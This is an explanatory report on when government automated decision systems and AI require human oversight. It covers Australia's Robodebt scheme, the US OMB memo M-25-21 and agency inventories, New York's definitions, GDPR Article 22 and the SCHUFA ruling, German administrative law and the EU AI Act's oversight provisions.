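# When Government AI Needs a Human in the Loop, and When Automated Security Scanning Does Not

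## What does a human in the loop do in government?

Government agencies use software to decide, or help officials decide, who gets a benefit, visa or job, and whom to investigate. They also use it to search their own networks for weaknesses and attacks. A "human in the loop" is a person who must approve or make each decision before it takes effect. Rules in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and Canada often require such a person, or at least someone who can stop the system, when agencies use software to make or inform decisions about people, but seldom when they use it to scan computer systems.

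The phrase "human in the loop" came into government from several fields. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces it to aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning. In aviation, the person's job is to prevent harm; with autonomous weapons, it is to authorise the consequential act; and in machine learning, people's corrections help to train the model. These are different jobs, and an official cannot tell from the phrase which one to do. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) complain that writers use the phrase to suggest safety without examining what the person does.

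### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services ran a scheme, nicknamed Robodebt, to recover overpaid benefits. Its software compared the income recipients declared with what their employers reported to the tax office. If a recipient could not explain a difference, or did not respond, the software spread the employer's figure evenly over the period it covered and raised a debt for any fortnight in which the average was too high for the benefit. Someone who earned A$13,000 in six months and claimed benefits for the other six could appear to have earned A$500 in every fortnight of the year.

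Before Robodebt, officers checked about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacting the recipient and, if necessary, the employer. Under Robodebt, the department sent 20,000 notices a week and hoped to do almost entirely without its officers. The government eventually repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. In July 2023, a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, found the scheme "neither fair nor legal". The Tasmanian Times reprinted the overview of the commission's report in *Report* (2023).

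Robodebt was rule-based software, not machine learning. People wrote the averaging formula and the computer applied it. In the Centre for Augmented Reasoning's *Robodebt needed more AI, not less* (2023), the centre's director, Anton van den Hengel, insisted that the failures were ordinary human decisions which automation had magnified. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes a lawyer, Raymond Sun, who took the Robodebt report's basic message to be that there should have been a human in the loop. These readings are compatible, because officials chose a bad rule and also removed the people who would have seen its effects in individual files.

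The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made two recommendations on automation. They call for a consistent legal framework, a clear path to review, a plain explanation of how each system works, business rules open to independent experts, and a body to audit the systems. Neither asks for a person to approve each decision. The government accepted all the commission's recommendations, some only in principle, according to Services Australia's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. An opinion column in The New Daily (2026) complained that nothing had changed on the framework or the audit body. Carney, in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, thinks the wider reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the structural causes. In June 2026 a court approved a further A$475 million for about 125,000 claimants, and SBS News' *Robodebt victims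 share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) put the total cost to the government above A$2.4 billion.

### In, on and over the loop

The Australian Digital Transformation Agency's *Key terms* describes a human in the loop as a person who reviews inputs and outputs and makes the final decision. The file checks that Robodebt replaced had such a person. A mismatch in the data was only a reason to open a file. A debt arose only after an officer had looked for evidence and concluded that the recipient owed one.

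A human on the loop watches a system that acts by itself, and can intervene. For example, a ministry's security software might cut a laptop off the network as soon as it detects an infection, while an analyst on duty sees the alert and can reconnect the machine. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), the difference is what happens by default. The process produces a decision without the analyst, who can only veto, change or confirm it. On this account, even an analyst who chooses not to act contributes something, because he would have stopped a defective output. That is true only if he would have noticed the defect in time. An analyst with one hour to read four hundred alerts is still on the loop, but he contributes nothing to the handling of most of them.

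A human over the loop sets the system's limits and reviews its overall results, not each case. *Principles into Practice*, which deals with military AI, describes this as strategic oversight without granular control, in which the human may have too little information to know when to step in. Robodebt's managers were in roughly this position. They set the averaging rule and then tracked the number of reviews completed and the money saved, according to passages of the commission's report in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. Throughout 2016, the minister received reports of resounding success. Wrong debts raised the totals as much as correct ones, so nobody could have detected the errors from the totals alone.

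The Digital Transformation Agency's list has no term for this position, which falls between "on the loop" and "out of the loop" (a system that decides without any human interaction). The two may look much the same to somebody opening a debt notice.

### Decision support, automated decisions and security tools

Whether an agency needs a person, and in which position, depends on what the system does. Three questions separate the main kinds.

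| | What is the output about? | What follows from it? | Who can undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision support | A person: a score, a recommendation or a draft | Nothing, until an official decides | The official beforehand; a tribunal or court afterwards |
| Automated decision | A person: a payment, a refusal or a debt | The decision takes effect without a person having considered the case | The agency, a tribunal or a court, usually after the person complains |
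| Security tool | A machine, a file or a connection | An alert, and sometimes a block or a quarantine | The agency's own technical staff |

The line between decision support and automated decisions is blurry. In the Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making*, a Senate committee lists five uses of automation: making the final decision, making an interim one, recommending a decision to an official, guiding the official through facts and law, and automating part of the fact-finding. Software that only assembles the file leaves the decision formally with the official but determines what the official sees. An official who accepts every recommendation signs and delays the decisions without changing any of them. The committee also notes that such automation is older than AI and includes systems that only calculate a payment from a formula in a statute. For the person who receives the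 result, the technique matters less than the answers to the three questions.

Security tools differ from both in where their mistakes land. When a scanner wrongly quarantines a harmless file, the agency itself suffers first, and the people who run the scanner can usually release the file. (A tool that locks an employee's account touches a person as well, so even this line has gaps.)

Undoing a decision about a person is harder, and correcting it may never fix the cause. Robodebt recipients could appeal to a tribunal, but they first had to work out how the debt had come about, which the department's papers made almost impossible. For those who managed it, tribunal members set aside the debts, ruling that an average cannot by itself prove what anyone earned, but they had no power to change the rule that produced them. According to the overview in the Tasmanian Times, the department corrected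 those individual cases and went on averaging everybody else's income.

The columnist in The New Daily made a newer, stronger allegation that in some current Australian programmes a reviewer, even at the tribunal, can only order another assessment, after which the system makes the decision again. If this is right, no human makes the decision in those programmes, even on appeal. The claim comes from a single opinion piece, so it should be treated with caution.

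### What is different about a public body

Banks and employers also use software to judge people. Public bodies face heavier demands, and Robodebt failed nearly all of them.

An agency needs legal authority for what it does. Australia's Social Security Act tied benefits to the income a person actually received in each fortnight, and in late 2014 government lawyers warned that averaging income might not be consistent with it. The scheme went ahead without a change in the law. In 2019 the Federal Court declared that averaged income data could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed. Human review could not have fixed this, because even an officer who carefully checked each averaged debt would have been approving unlawful debts.

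An agency must also give reasons. Robodebt's notices did not explain how the software had calculated the debt. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2023) pointed out that recipients therefore could not tell whether a debt was wrong or unlawful, and could hardly contest it. The Australian Council of Social Service asked the Senate committee for a rule requiring agencies to give everyone affected by an automated decision the reasons for it, including an understandable and technically accurate explanation of how the agency had used AI.

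Another duty is to hear the person affected. Robodebt formally did this by inviting recipients to correct the figures online, but the department deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number out of its letters to push people towards the website. It asked for proof of earnings up to five years old, although it had told people on its website to keep payslips for six months. The 2015 pilots had already shown that only about 40 per cent of recipients made contact, yet the software treated a failure to respond as if it were evidence.

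Finally, a customer who distrusts one bank's credit model can try another bank, but a country has one benefits agency, and that agency has powers no shop or lender has. The department could withhold part of a recipient's current payments. It could also have tax refunds and savings seized, mostly through notices that its systems generated automatically, and recipients faced the threat of an order forbidding them to leave the country. The New South Wales Council for Civil Liberties told the Senate committee that private firms may have an interest in keeping their models secret, but government should meet a higher standard of transparency and accountability.

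### Four reasons to want a person

An agency has to know why it wants a human in the loop, because the reason determines who the right human is. *Human in the loop in AI risk management*, from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, makes this point and adds that people can compound a system's errors as well as correct them. People often conflate four reasons for having a human in the loop.

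One job is to catch errors. To do this, a person needs evidence that the system lacks and time to use it. Robodebt's errors were obvious. In the department's own analysis from 2014, just over 95 per cent of averaged debts differed from the amount that staff calculated by hand, according to a summary of the inquiry that the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet released. But having people involved would not have been enough to prevent these errors. In 2015 the department ran a manual version of the scheme, in which staff still relied on employers' figures when a recipient did not reply. A whistleblower later alleged that officers were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence that recipients had already supplied. A person who applies the same rule to the same data will make the same mistake. Experiments on whether reviewers with more freedom do better have had mixed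 results at best. If catching errors is the only aim, the checker does not have to be human, and an agency could use a second program or a random audit if it found that more reliable.

Officials may also need to use discretion when the system has made no error. If two people owe the same sum, an official may rightly pursue one and give the other time to pay. The Royal Commission wanted staff to take each person's circumstances into account before starting recovery, which requires judgment and cannot be done by checking sums. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a study of policing, argues that a narrow tool can do a technical task while the officer decides whether the output makes sense in a context the software does not cover. The paper argues that this division of labour breaks down with general-purpose AI, which can do the analysis too, because an officer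 who wants to judge the analysis properly must spend the time and attention that the tool was supposed to save. That seems right for an investigation file of several hundred pages, but less obviously so for a two-line recommendation about a late payment.

Agencies also want somebody to answer for the result, which depends much more on a reviewer's authority than on his presence. Arthur Sidney, a lawyer who advises on AI governance, writes in FedScoop's *Just having a 'human in the loop' is not AI governance* that a reviewer can satisfy the formal requirement while lacking the information, expertise, time or institutional support to challenge the system. He would prefer named officials with the power to suspend it. The danger is that whoever signed off gets the blame. One doctor told the Senate committee that physicians should not have to answer for machines whose algorithms and data they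 did not fully understand, and a benefits clerk could say the same. According to *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025), Ben Green's 2022 study of oversight policies found that they lend legitimacy to flawed government algorithms and protect vendors and agencies from accountability.

The last reason is respect for the person judged. The New South Wales Council for Civil Liberties wanted people to be able to speak to a "natural person" about a decision, and the Law Council of Australia told the same committee that only humans should make some government decisions. Van den Hengel told the committee that a machine's bias is easier to measure than a human's. If he is right, some claimants would get a fairer result from the machine, and anyone who values a hearing only for its result should then prefer the machine. But anyone who thinks the state owes people an official who will listen and can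 change the outcome should still want a human for at least some decisions. Robodebt's recipients had reason to complain about both their results and the lack of such an official. Security scanners judge files rather than people, so a person who reviews their alerts is there mainly to catch errors and to answer for what the scanners block.

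## When must US agencies keep a human involved?

US federal agencies must arrange human oversight of an AI system when its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects rights or safety, but they seldom have to make a person approve each decision. The rule comes from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises agency management. OMB issued it on 3 April 2025 in M-25-21, a memo titled *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, and gave agencies a year to comply. OMB appears not to have amended the memorandum since, and the government's personnel office was still applying it in August 2026.

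### Which uses the rule covers

An agency must first determine whether its software counts as AI. OMB's definition excludes any system that only follows rules written by people. Robodebt's averaging formula was such a rule, so a US agency could run the same scheme today without M-25-21 applying to it, although ordinary benefits law still would. Complexity doesn't matter, so a small statistical model that learned three weights from old cases counts as AI, while an eligibility program with ten thousand handwritten rules does not. This distinction makes sense if the concern is that nobody can explain a model's output, but much less sense if the concern is that people will be given incorrect debts.

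The agency then applies the central test. AI is "high-impact" when its output "serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on one of six things:

- a person's or organisation's civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes
- access to critical government resources or services
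- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets or resources, including valuable property and information that the government has marked as sensitive or classified

The test's wording is "a principal basis", though people often quote it as "the principal basis". A decision can have more than one. If an official gives equal weight to a fraud score and a claimant's bank statements, both are principal bases, and on a natural reading the score is still high-impact.

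OMB also lists 15 categories of use that it presumes to be high-impact, so that agencies don't have to start from scratch each time. The table groups them by subject.

| Area | Uses that OMB presumes to be high-impact |
|---|---|
| Physical safety | Safety functions of infrastructure, emergency services and traffic control; robots, vehicles and defensive measures that could badly injure someone; hazardous chemicals and biological agents; design and testing of structures or equipment whose failure would be dangerous |
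| Health care | Medical devices, diagnosis and treatment; allocation of care under public insurance; control of insurance costs |
| Buildings and trade | Access to government facilities and their security; enforcement of sanctions and export controls |
| Speech and language | Blocking or hiding protected speech; translation that is legally binding or directly informs a decision |
| Policing | Risk scores for individuals, identification of suspects, crime forecasts, social media monitoring, sentencing and parole; biometric identification of people in public places |
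| Immigration | Risk assessments of foreign nationals who want to enter or stay |
| Benefits and services | Applications, continued eligibility, fraud detection and penalties; control of access to the computer systems people use to claim |
| Federal jobs | Screening, hiring, pay, promotion, discipline, dismissal and reassignment |

The presumption covers only AI "that serves as a principal basis" for a decision, so an agency must still apply that test to the uses on the list. An agency can also rebut the presumption if an official sends a written explanation to its chief AI officer, a senior official whom each agency must appoint to oversee its use of AI.

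### Whether a reviewer takes a use out of the rule

OMB states explicitly in the memo that a use can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision, so an agency cannot avoid the rule merely by having an official sign off. But OMB adds in a footnote that AI can be used in a high-impact kind of decision without being high-impact itself, if its output is not really a principal basis for the result. That could be the case if a human reviewer does enough independent work.

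In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets policy for federal hiring, concluded that AI is mostly not high-impact when agencies use it to write job announcements, evaluate applicants, check files before an offer or measure how hiring is going. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), OPM thinks the AI's output generally stops being a principal basis for the decision once an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the logic and adopts the work. OPM added that oversight alone does not exempt a use, because the official's own review has to supply the justification for the decision.

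This is a fair reading of the footnote, and it describes a good reviewer, but a problem remains for applicants whose files nobody opens. Suppose 800 people apply for a post, the software ranks them, and a manager carefully studies the top 20. Her review may well justify the offer she makes, but it cannot justify rejecting the other 780, who were in practice rejected on the ranking alone.

Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told FedScoop that the guidance was generally a positive step because it gave agencies clear instructions. He objected to its treatment of applicant evaluation, since a tool that assesses and recommends candidates will probably strongly influence who gets the job. If an agency classifies a tool as not high-impact because managers carefully review the data themselves, it also no longer has to do the testing, training and monitoring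 that could show whether they do.

Not all agencies have interpreted the test as OPM does. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) labelled its own AI résumé screener high-impact before retiring it in 2026, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026).

Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, would prefer to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, she said this is much easier to determine than whether the AI is a principal basis for the decision. She is right, but her test would also cover a lot of harmless software, such as a program that sorts incoming applications by postcode. OMB seems to see merit in the broader view, because its memo describes the risks from AI more broadly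 than it defines the trigger for safeguards. Those risks include cases where the system "merely informs" a decision, where a human oversees it, and where it silently declines to act.

### What agencies must do for high-impact AI

Once a use is high-impact, the agency must follow seven minimum practices:

1. Test the system before deployment, in a way that reflects the results expected in real use. If a vendor will not share the code or the model, the agency can query the system and examine its answers.
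2. Write an impact assessment covering the purpose, the data, the costs and the possible effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not help to develop the system must review it, and a named person must sign to accept the risk.
3. Monitor the system after deployment, with periodic human review where feasible.
4. Train the people who operate it, and assess them.
5. Provide human oversight, intervention and accountability, and a fail-safe where practicable.
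6. Give affected people access to human review and an appeal, when appropriate.
7. Let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate.

Only the fifth and sixth practices involve a person in individual decisions. On oversight, OMB requires "human oversight, intervention, and accountability suitable for high-impact use cases" but does not define "suitable". It also does not specify whether the person must act before or after the decision, how many cases one person may handle, or whether that person must see the underlying evidence. A human in the loop would satisfy the requirement, a human on the loop probably would too, and for some uses an agency could argue that a human over the loop is enough.

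The fail-safe has to be "appropriate", and agencies need one only when it is practicable and consistent with their existing practices. OMB gives no example of a fail-safe for a decision about a person. For a benefits system, a sensible one might keep payments going until an official had looked at the case. Robodebt did the reverse, raising debts against recipients who did not respond. The memo's one example instead concerns automatic safety mechanisms, which may have to act at once. OMB accepts that requiring a person to approve the action first would be impracticable, but the agency must still decide who oversees the mechanism and who is accountable for it.

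The requirement on appeals is a little firmer. Agencies must give people affected by AI-enabled decisions "a timely human review and a chance to appeal any negative impacts", but again only "when appropriate". An agency may extend an appeals process it already has. For many benefits decisions, this may not change claimants' formal rights, because they could already appeal. The review also comes only after the harm, and the person harmed has to seek it.

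OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires agencies to state, for each deployed high-impact use, whether they have tested it, assessed its impact, trained its operators, and set up a fail-safe and an appeal process. The annual reporting form has no question about whether a person reviews the decisions or how often that person changes one, which may reflect OMB's priorities. An agency could complete every field truthfully without disclosing who, if anyone, looks at a case before the decision takes effect.

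Staffing may determine whether agencies keep a human involved, whatever the rules require. In October 2026, an IT official at the Agriculture Department called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). M-25-21 sets no minimum number of reviewers, so an agency that loses staff can switch from approving each case to reviewing a sample and still say its oversight is suitable.

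### Pilots and waivers

Agencies can run a pilot without the seven practices if it is small and short and the chief AI officer certifies it, but they must still apply the practices "where practicable". Where possible, people who deal with the system must be able to opt in and out, with enough notice to make an informed choice.

For a full deployment, the chief AI officer can waive one or more practices for a particular system. The officer must first find in writing, based on that system and its context, that compliance would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer cannot delegate this power and must recertify each waiver every year. OMB requires agencies to report a waiver within 30 days and to publish a summary with the reasons. If the use is secret, the agency must at least include it in a published count.

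FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026) describes an October 2026 provision that goes further, letting the Department of Homeland Security's chief AI officer waive any requirement in the department's internal AI directive, including its list of prohibited uses. A department's directive cannot override OMB's memo, so the conditions above should still apply to waivers of the seven practices. But the officer can now waive any stricter rule the department had set for itself.

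### What changed from the previous memo

M-25-21 replaced the Biden administration's Memorandum M-24-10, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2024), and merged its separate categories for "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI. Under the old memo, agencies had to flag AI that would "control or significantly influence" an outcome, according to *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a study by the think tank Brookings of the inventories in which agencies list their AI uses. The new test is narrower on its face, because a score can significantly influence an official without being a principal basis for his decision. The new memo kept much else, including the chief AI officers, the inventories, the waivers and the exclusion of national security systems. The Federation of American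 Scientists describes it as more flexible and more dependent on each agency's choices.

Agencies have reclassified fewer uses under the narrower test than its wording would suggest. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those that agencies had flagged under the old test, 175 remained high-impact and 32 did not. For more than half of the 32, agencies said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Nine of them were law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, and the downgrades included machine learning that helps FBI field offices triage threats. Another eight uses became high-impact for the first time. Most of the uses in the 2025 inventory are new, and the comparison cannot show how agencies would have classified those under the old test.

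### National security systems

M-25-21 does not apply to AI that is part of a national security system, a legal category that broadly covers intelligence work, military command, weapons and classified information. Intelligence agencies are also exempt from the seven practices for their other systems, although OMB encourages them to comply. The Defense Department does not have to submit an inventory, but it must apply the practices to high-impact AI outside its national security systems and intelligence agencies. A payroll or hiring tool at the Pentagon could therefore fall under the rule.

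In June 2026 President Trump replaced the Biden administration's separate policy for national security systems. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinds National Security Memorandum-25 and its accompanying guidance. It gives OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems 90 days to issue a new policy on governing AI in these systems. That policy should be as consistent as possible with rules such as M-25-21, but only "to the extent appropriate". The Pentagon also has 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons.

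NSPM-11 does not itself require a person to approve any decision. The phrase "human oversight" appears only once, in a complaint that America's competitors neglect such oversight. Instead, the White House relies on the chain of command, in which commanders and agency heads remain accountable for respecting civil liberties and the law. AI must also be "controllable", which means that people can monitor how it operates and correct it. In this report's terms, that is a human on or over the loop. A stricter requirement could still appear in the policies the memorandum orders or in its classified annex.

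### What agencies had done by the deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the seven practices in place for high-impact AI or safely stop using it. By then they had reported about 3,600 uses and classed 445 of them, or 12.3 per cent, as high-impact. The year before, Brookings counted 351 rights- or safety-impacting uses, or 16.5 per cent of a smaller total. Part of the fall in the share is due to NASA rather than the narrower test. NASA raised its count from 18 uses to 425, mainly by reporting research projects it had previously left out, and classed only one of them as high-impact. Without NASA, the 2025 share would be about 14 per cent.

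Three departments account for most of the high-impact uses. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent tabulation of OMB's file, attributes 215 to Veterans Affairs, 114 to Justice and 55 to Homeland Security. The Department of Health and Human Services reported the most AI uses of any agency, 447, and classified two of them as high-impact.

Agencies also decided that 110 uses in categories presumed to be high-impact were not high-impact, according to FedScoop. They accepted the label for roughly four times as many. Many cited the principal-basis test, which Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings study, called "extremely narrow". Some reclassifications look reasonable. The Energy Department removed the high-impact label from two of Microsoft's general-purpose Copilot assistants at a national laboratory, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same for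 a records management system, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

Other changes are harder to defend. Homeland Security did not publish its update until July. By then Customs and Border Protection had downgraded an identity tool for travellers without giving a reason, and had deleted the entries on safeguards that it had already completed. ICE moved its licence plate reader back to pilot status, although the department's own inventory gave September 2025 as the date it became operational. FedScoop noted that ICE also offered no justification and removed the safeguard entries.

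Agencies hardly used waivers. FedScoop found one in force at the Energy Department, and no official total for the whole government seems to exist. That waiver excused a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which the department did not class as high-impact, from independent review. Waivers are the most demanding way to avoid the requirements, because the chief AI officer must personally justify each one and renew it every year. An agency that can call a system a pilot, or decide that its output is not a principal basis for a decision, has little reason to ask for a waiver. The small number of waivers is therefore poor evidence that agencies are complying.

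Brookings found that the records for more than 85 per cent of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about safeguards. The table shows AI Analytics' count for four safeguards across all 445 high-impact uses.

| Safeguard | Established | In progress | Not applicable | Not stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | 45 | 82 | 0 | 318 |
| Operator training | 45 | 82 | 0 | 318 |
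| Fail-safe | 37 | 81 | 10 | 317 |
| Appeal process | 16 | 78 | 34 | 317 |

These figures overstate the problem. Agencies must complete these fields only for systems they have fully deployed, so many of the blanks are legitimate, and a blank does not mean a safeguard is missing. Some agencies have also updated their inventories. Veterans Affairs, for example, completed the fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, which include tools that help review colonoscopies and breast examinations, and withdrew four others from deployment.

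The appeals row is worrying even for only the 128 uses for which agencies answered. Agencies had an established appeal process for one in eight and considered appeals inapplicable to about a quarter. In its July update, Homeland Security also called an appeal process inapplicable to Answer Engine, an airport screening tool it had just reclassified as high-impact. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop that the tool could lead to someone being detained or denied the freedom to travel. If he is right, it is hard to see why an appeal process would not apply.

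### New York's definition of human review

M-25-21 binds only federal agencies, and states write rules for their own. New York has added an article on government use of automated decision-making tools to its State Technology Law. The article's definitions, set out in the New York State Senate's *Section 501 Definitions* (2025), take effect on 12 December 2026 and settle several points that OMB left open.

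The first is which software counts. New York's definition covers software that uses algorithms, computational models or AI to "automate, support, or replace human decision-making". Software that only supports a decision is included, so an agency could not argue, as OPM does, that a tool falls outside the definition because an official uses his own judgment. The software does not have to learn from data, so Robodebt's formula would almost certainly qualify. Basic tools such as calculators and spreadsheets are exempt, as is internal management software, as long as they do not materially affect anyone's rights, benefits, safety or welfare. A separate section covers tools for employment decisions.

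"Government agency" is also a broad term here, covering counties, towns, school districts, police and fire districts, public authorities and the two public university systems. Bodies like these make many of the decisions that affect people most directly, such as those about school places and local benefits, without involving a federal agency.

"Meaningful human review" means review, oversight and control of the process by one or more people. They must understand the tool's risks, limitations and functions, be trained to use it, and have authority to intervene or alter the decision, including the power to approve, deny or modify the tool's recommendations. A clerk who can only forward the software's result would not meet this definition, nor would a manager with full authority who doesn't know how the tool works.

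The definition is much more exact than "suitable" oversight, but it concerns who the reviewer is and what they may do. It does not set a minimum time per case or require the reviewer to look at evidence the tool did not use. A trained official with all the necessary powers could approve 300 recommendations in an afternoon without opening a file, and the agency could plausibly claim that each had received meaningful human review.

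## When do European, British and Canadian rules require a human?

In the EU, data protection law determines whether a person must take part in a decision, and the AI Act determines whether people must be able to oversee the software used for it. Meaningful review by a person can exempt a decision from the data protection rule, but the AI Act covers the software whether or not anyone reviews its output. Britain has loosened the data protection rule it inherited from the EU, and Canada requires a human decision only where the likely harm is high.

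### What "solely automated" means

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed the use of personal data across the EU since May 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone a benefit clearly qualifies, and the GDPR's preamble also mentions software that turns down job applicants. Article 22 applies whatever technique is used, so it covers a fixed formula like Robodebt's, which M-25-21 would not cover, if nobody considers the case before the debt arises.

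Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, an organisation cannot avoid the article by fabricating human involvement, for example by having a clerk click "approve". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. The reviewer should also consider all the relevant data, which New York's otherwise similar definition of meaningful human review does not require.

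Article 22's three exceptions allow a solely automated decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards. Public bodies mostly need the third exception, because people seldom have a contract with a benefits agency, and someone who needs benefits to pay rent is hardly free to refuse consent. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data such as health records.

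The article expressly guarantees people human intervention and the chance to give their views and contest the decision when an organisation relies on contract or consent. When it relies on a law, the legislature chooses the safeguards. The preamble recommends human intervention in that case too, but it isn't binding. The guarantee is therefore less definite for the people who have the least choice about dealing with an organisation. Police and prosecutors come under a separate directive, which requires a right to human intervention whenever a law authorises a solely automated decision.

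### When a score counts as the decision

A rule that applies only to "solely" automated decisions could miss decision support, where a system advises an official who makes the decision. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) warned that many risks are similar in both cases, because officials may approve a recommendation without properly checking it or follow the computer to reduce their own responsibility.

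The EU Court of Justice ruled on part of the problem on 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt and sells the result to lenders. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score. When the applicant asked how the score was calculated, SCHUFA explained its method only in outline, citing trade secrets. It argued that it had only supplied information and that the bank had made the decision.

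The Court disagreed, holding that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The judges also worried that applicants would be left without an explanation if the score counted only as preparation. SCHUFA would not owe one because it had not decided anything, and the bank could not give one because it didn't know how the score worked. The Court treated Article 22 as a prohibition, so it applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

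The ruling concerned a private company's score and a private contract, but its reasoning applies fairly easily to government. If a ministry buys fraud scores from a contractor and its officials stop payments almost whenever the score is high, the contractor's scoring may itself count as the automated decision, which would need a basis in law. It is less clear how the ruling applies when one agency both produces and uses the score. In that case, asking the older question of whether the official had any real influence should usually lead to the same answer.

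"Draws strongly" has no numerical threshold. An official who agrees with the software in 98 per cent of cases may be rubber-stamping, or may be carefully checking a system that is usually right. Cases where the score conflicts with the rest of the file are more informative. If the official follows the score in nearly all of those, it is hard to argue that a person is deciding.

In a later case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court held that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula is not enough. This explanation may be more useful to a benefits claimant than a human reviewer, because if she knows which figure counted against her, she can show that it is wrong.

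Article 22 of the GDPR appears unchanged since the EU adopted it in 2016. The Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, changed the AI Act and the rules on aviation and machinery, but not the GDPR. In November 2025, the European Commission separately proposed rewording Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. The proposal, which appears not to have become law, would let organisations automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it. This change would matter more to banks than to benefits agencies, because the exception for decisions authorised by law would stay much the same.

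### How Germany allows full automation

Germany is an example of how a country can use that exception. Under section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, an authority may issue an individual decision fully automatically if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of judgement. This could cover a fee that the law sets by a vehicle's weight, but not a permit that an authority "may" grant, because somebody has to weigh the reasons for granting it.

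Tax and social security have their own codes. A tax office may issue an assessment automatically unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case, and a taxpayer can create such a reason by writing in a designated free-text field on the return. The software that selects returns for checking must also send officials a random sample, and officials must be able to select other cases themselves. A human is therefore over the loop for most returns and in the loop for unusual ones. A taxpayer who objects to an assessment gets the case re-examined.

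The social code likewise allows automatic decisions unless there is a reason for an official to intervene in the case. Authorities that automate must also consider relevant facts a person supplies that the automated procedure would miss, a requirement that could have helped people affected by Robodebt.

Section 35a's ban on automating discretionary decisions makes sense, because discretion is one of the better reasons to involve a person. But decisions that involve no discretion can still be wrong, as Robodebt's were. The free-text field, the random sample and the objection probably protect people affected by such decisions more than the ban does.

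### How a public-sector use becomes high-risk

The AI Act regulates software before it produces any decision. It divides duties between the provider, usually the organisation that develops a system or has it developed, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Most duties concern high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product such as a medical device, but most high-risk government uses qualify under the Act's Annex III.

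Annex III covers eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and training
- employment
- essential private and public services, including benefits
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- justice and democratic processes

Only the specific uses listed under each area are high-risk, and scanning an agency's own network for weaknesses is not one of them. Classification depends on the purpose the provider intends for the system, so a tool for assessing asylum applications is high-risk even before anyone uses it. Several entries also cover contractors acting on an authority's behalf.

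A government body can become a provider without writing any code. Data Protection Report (2026), a legal blog, warns that this can happen if an organisation puts a general-purpose tool to a high-risk use, or builds an agent for one. A personnel office that sets up an ordinary chatbot to sift CVs could therefore take on the developer's duties, including technical documentation and a formal assessment of whether the system complies with the Act.

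Software that only executes rules written by people generally falls outside the Act's definition of AI, so Robodebt's formula would probably escape the Act.

### What Articles 14 and 26 require

Article 14 is about design. The provider must build a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

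- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice when other evidence shows it is wrong
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

None of this requires a person to approve each decision. A human on the loop can satisfy Article 14 if the system gives them usable information and working controls. The clear exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a watch list. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this rule for police, border, migration and asylum work where it would be disproportionate.

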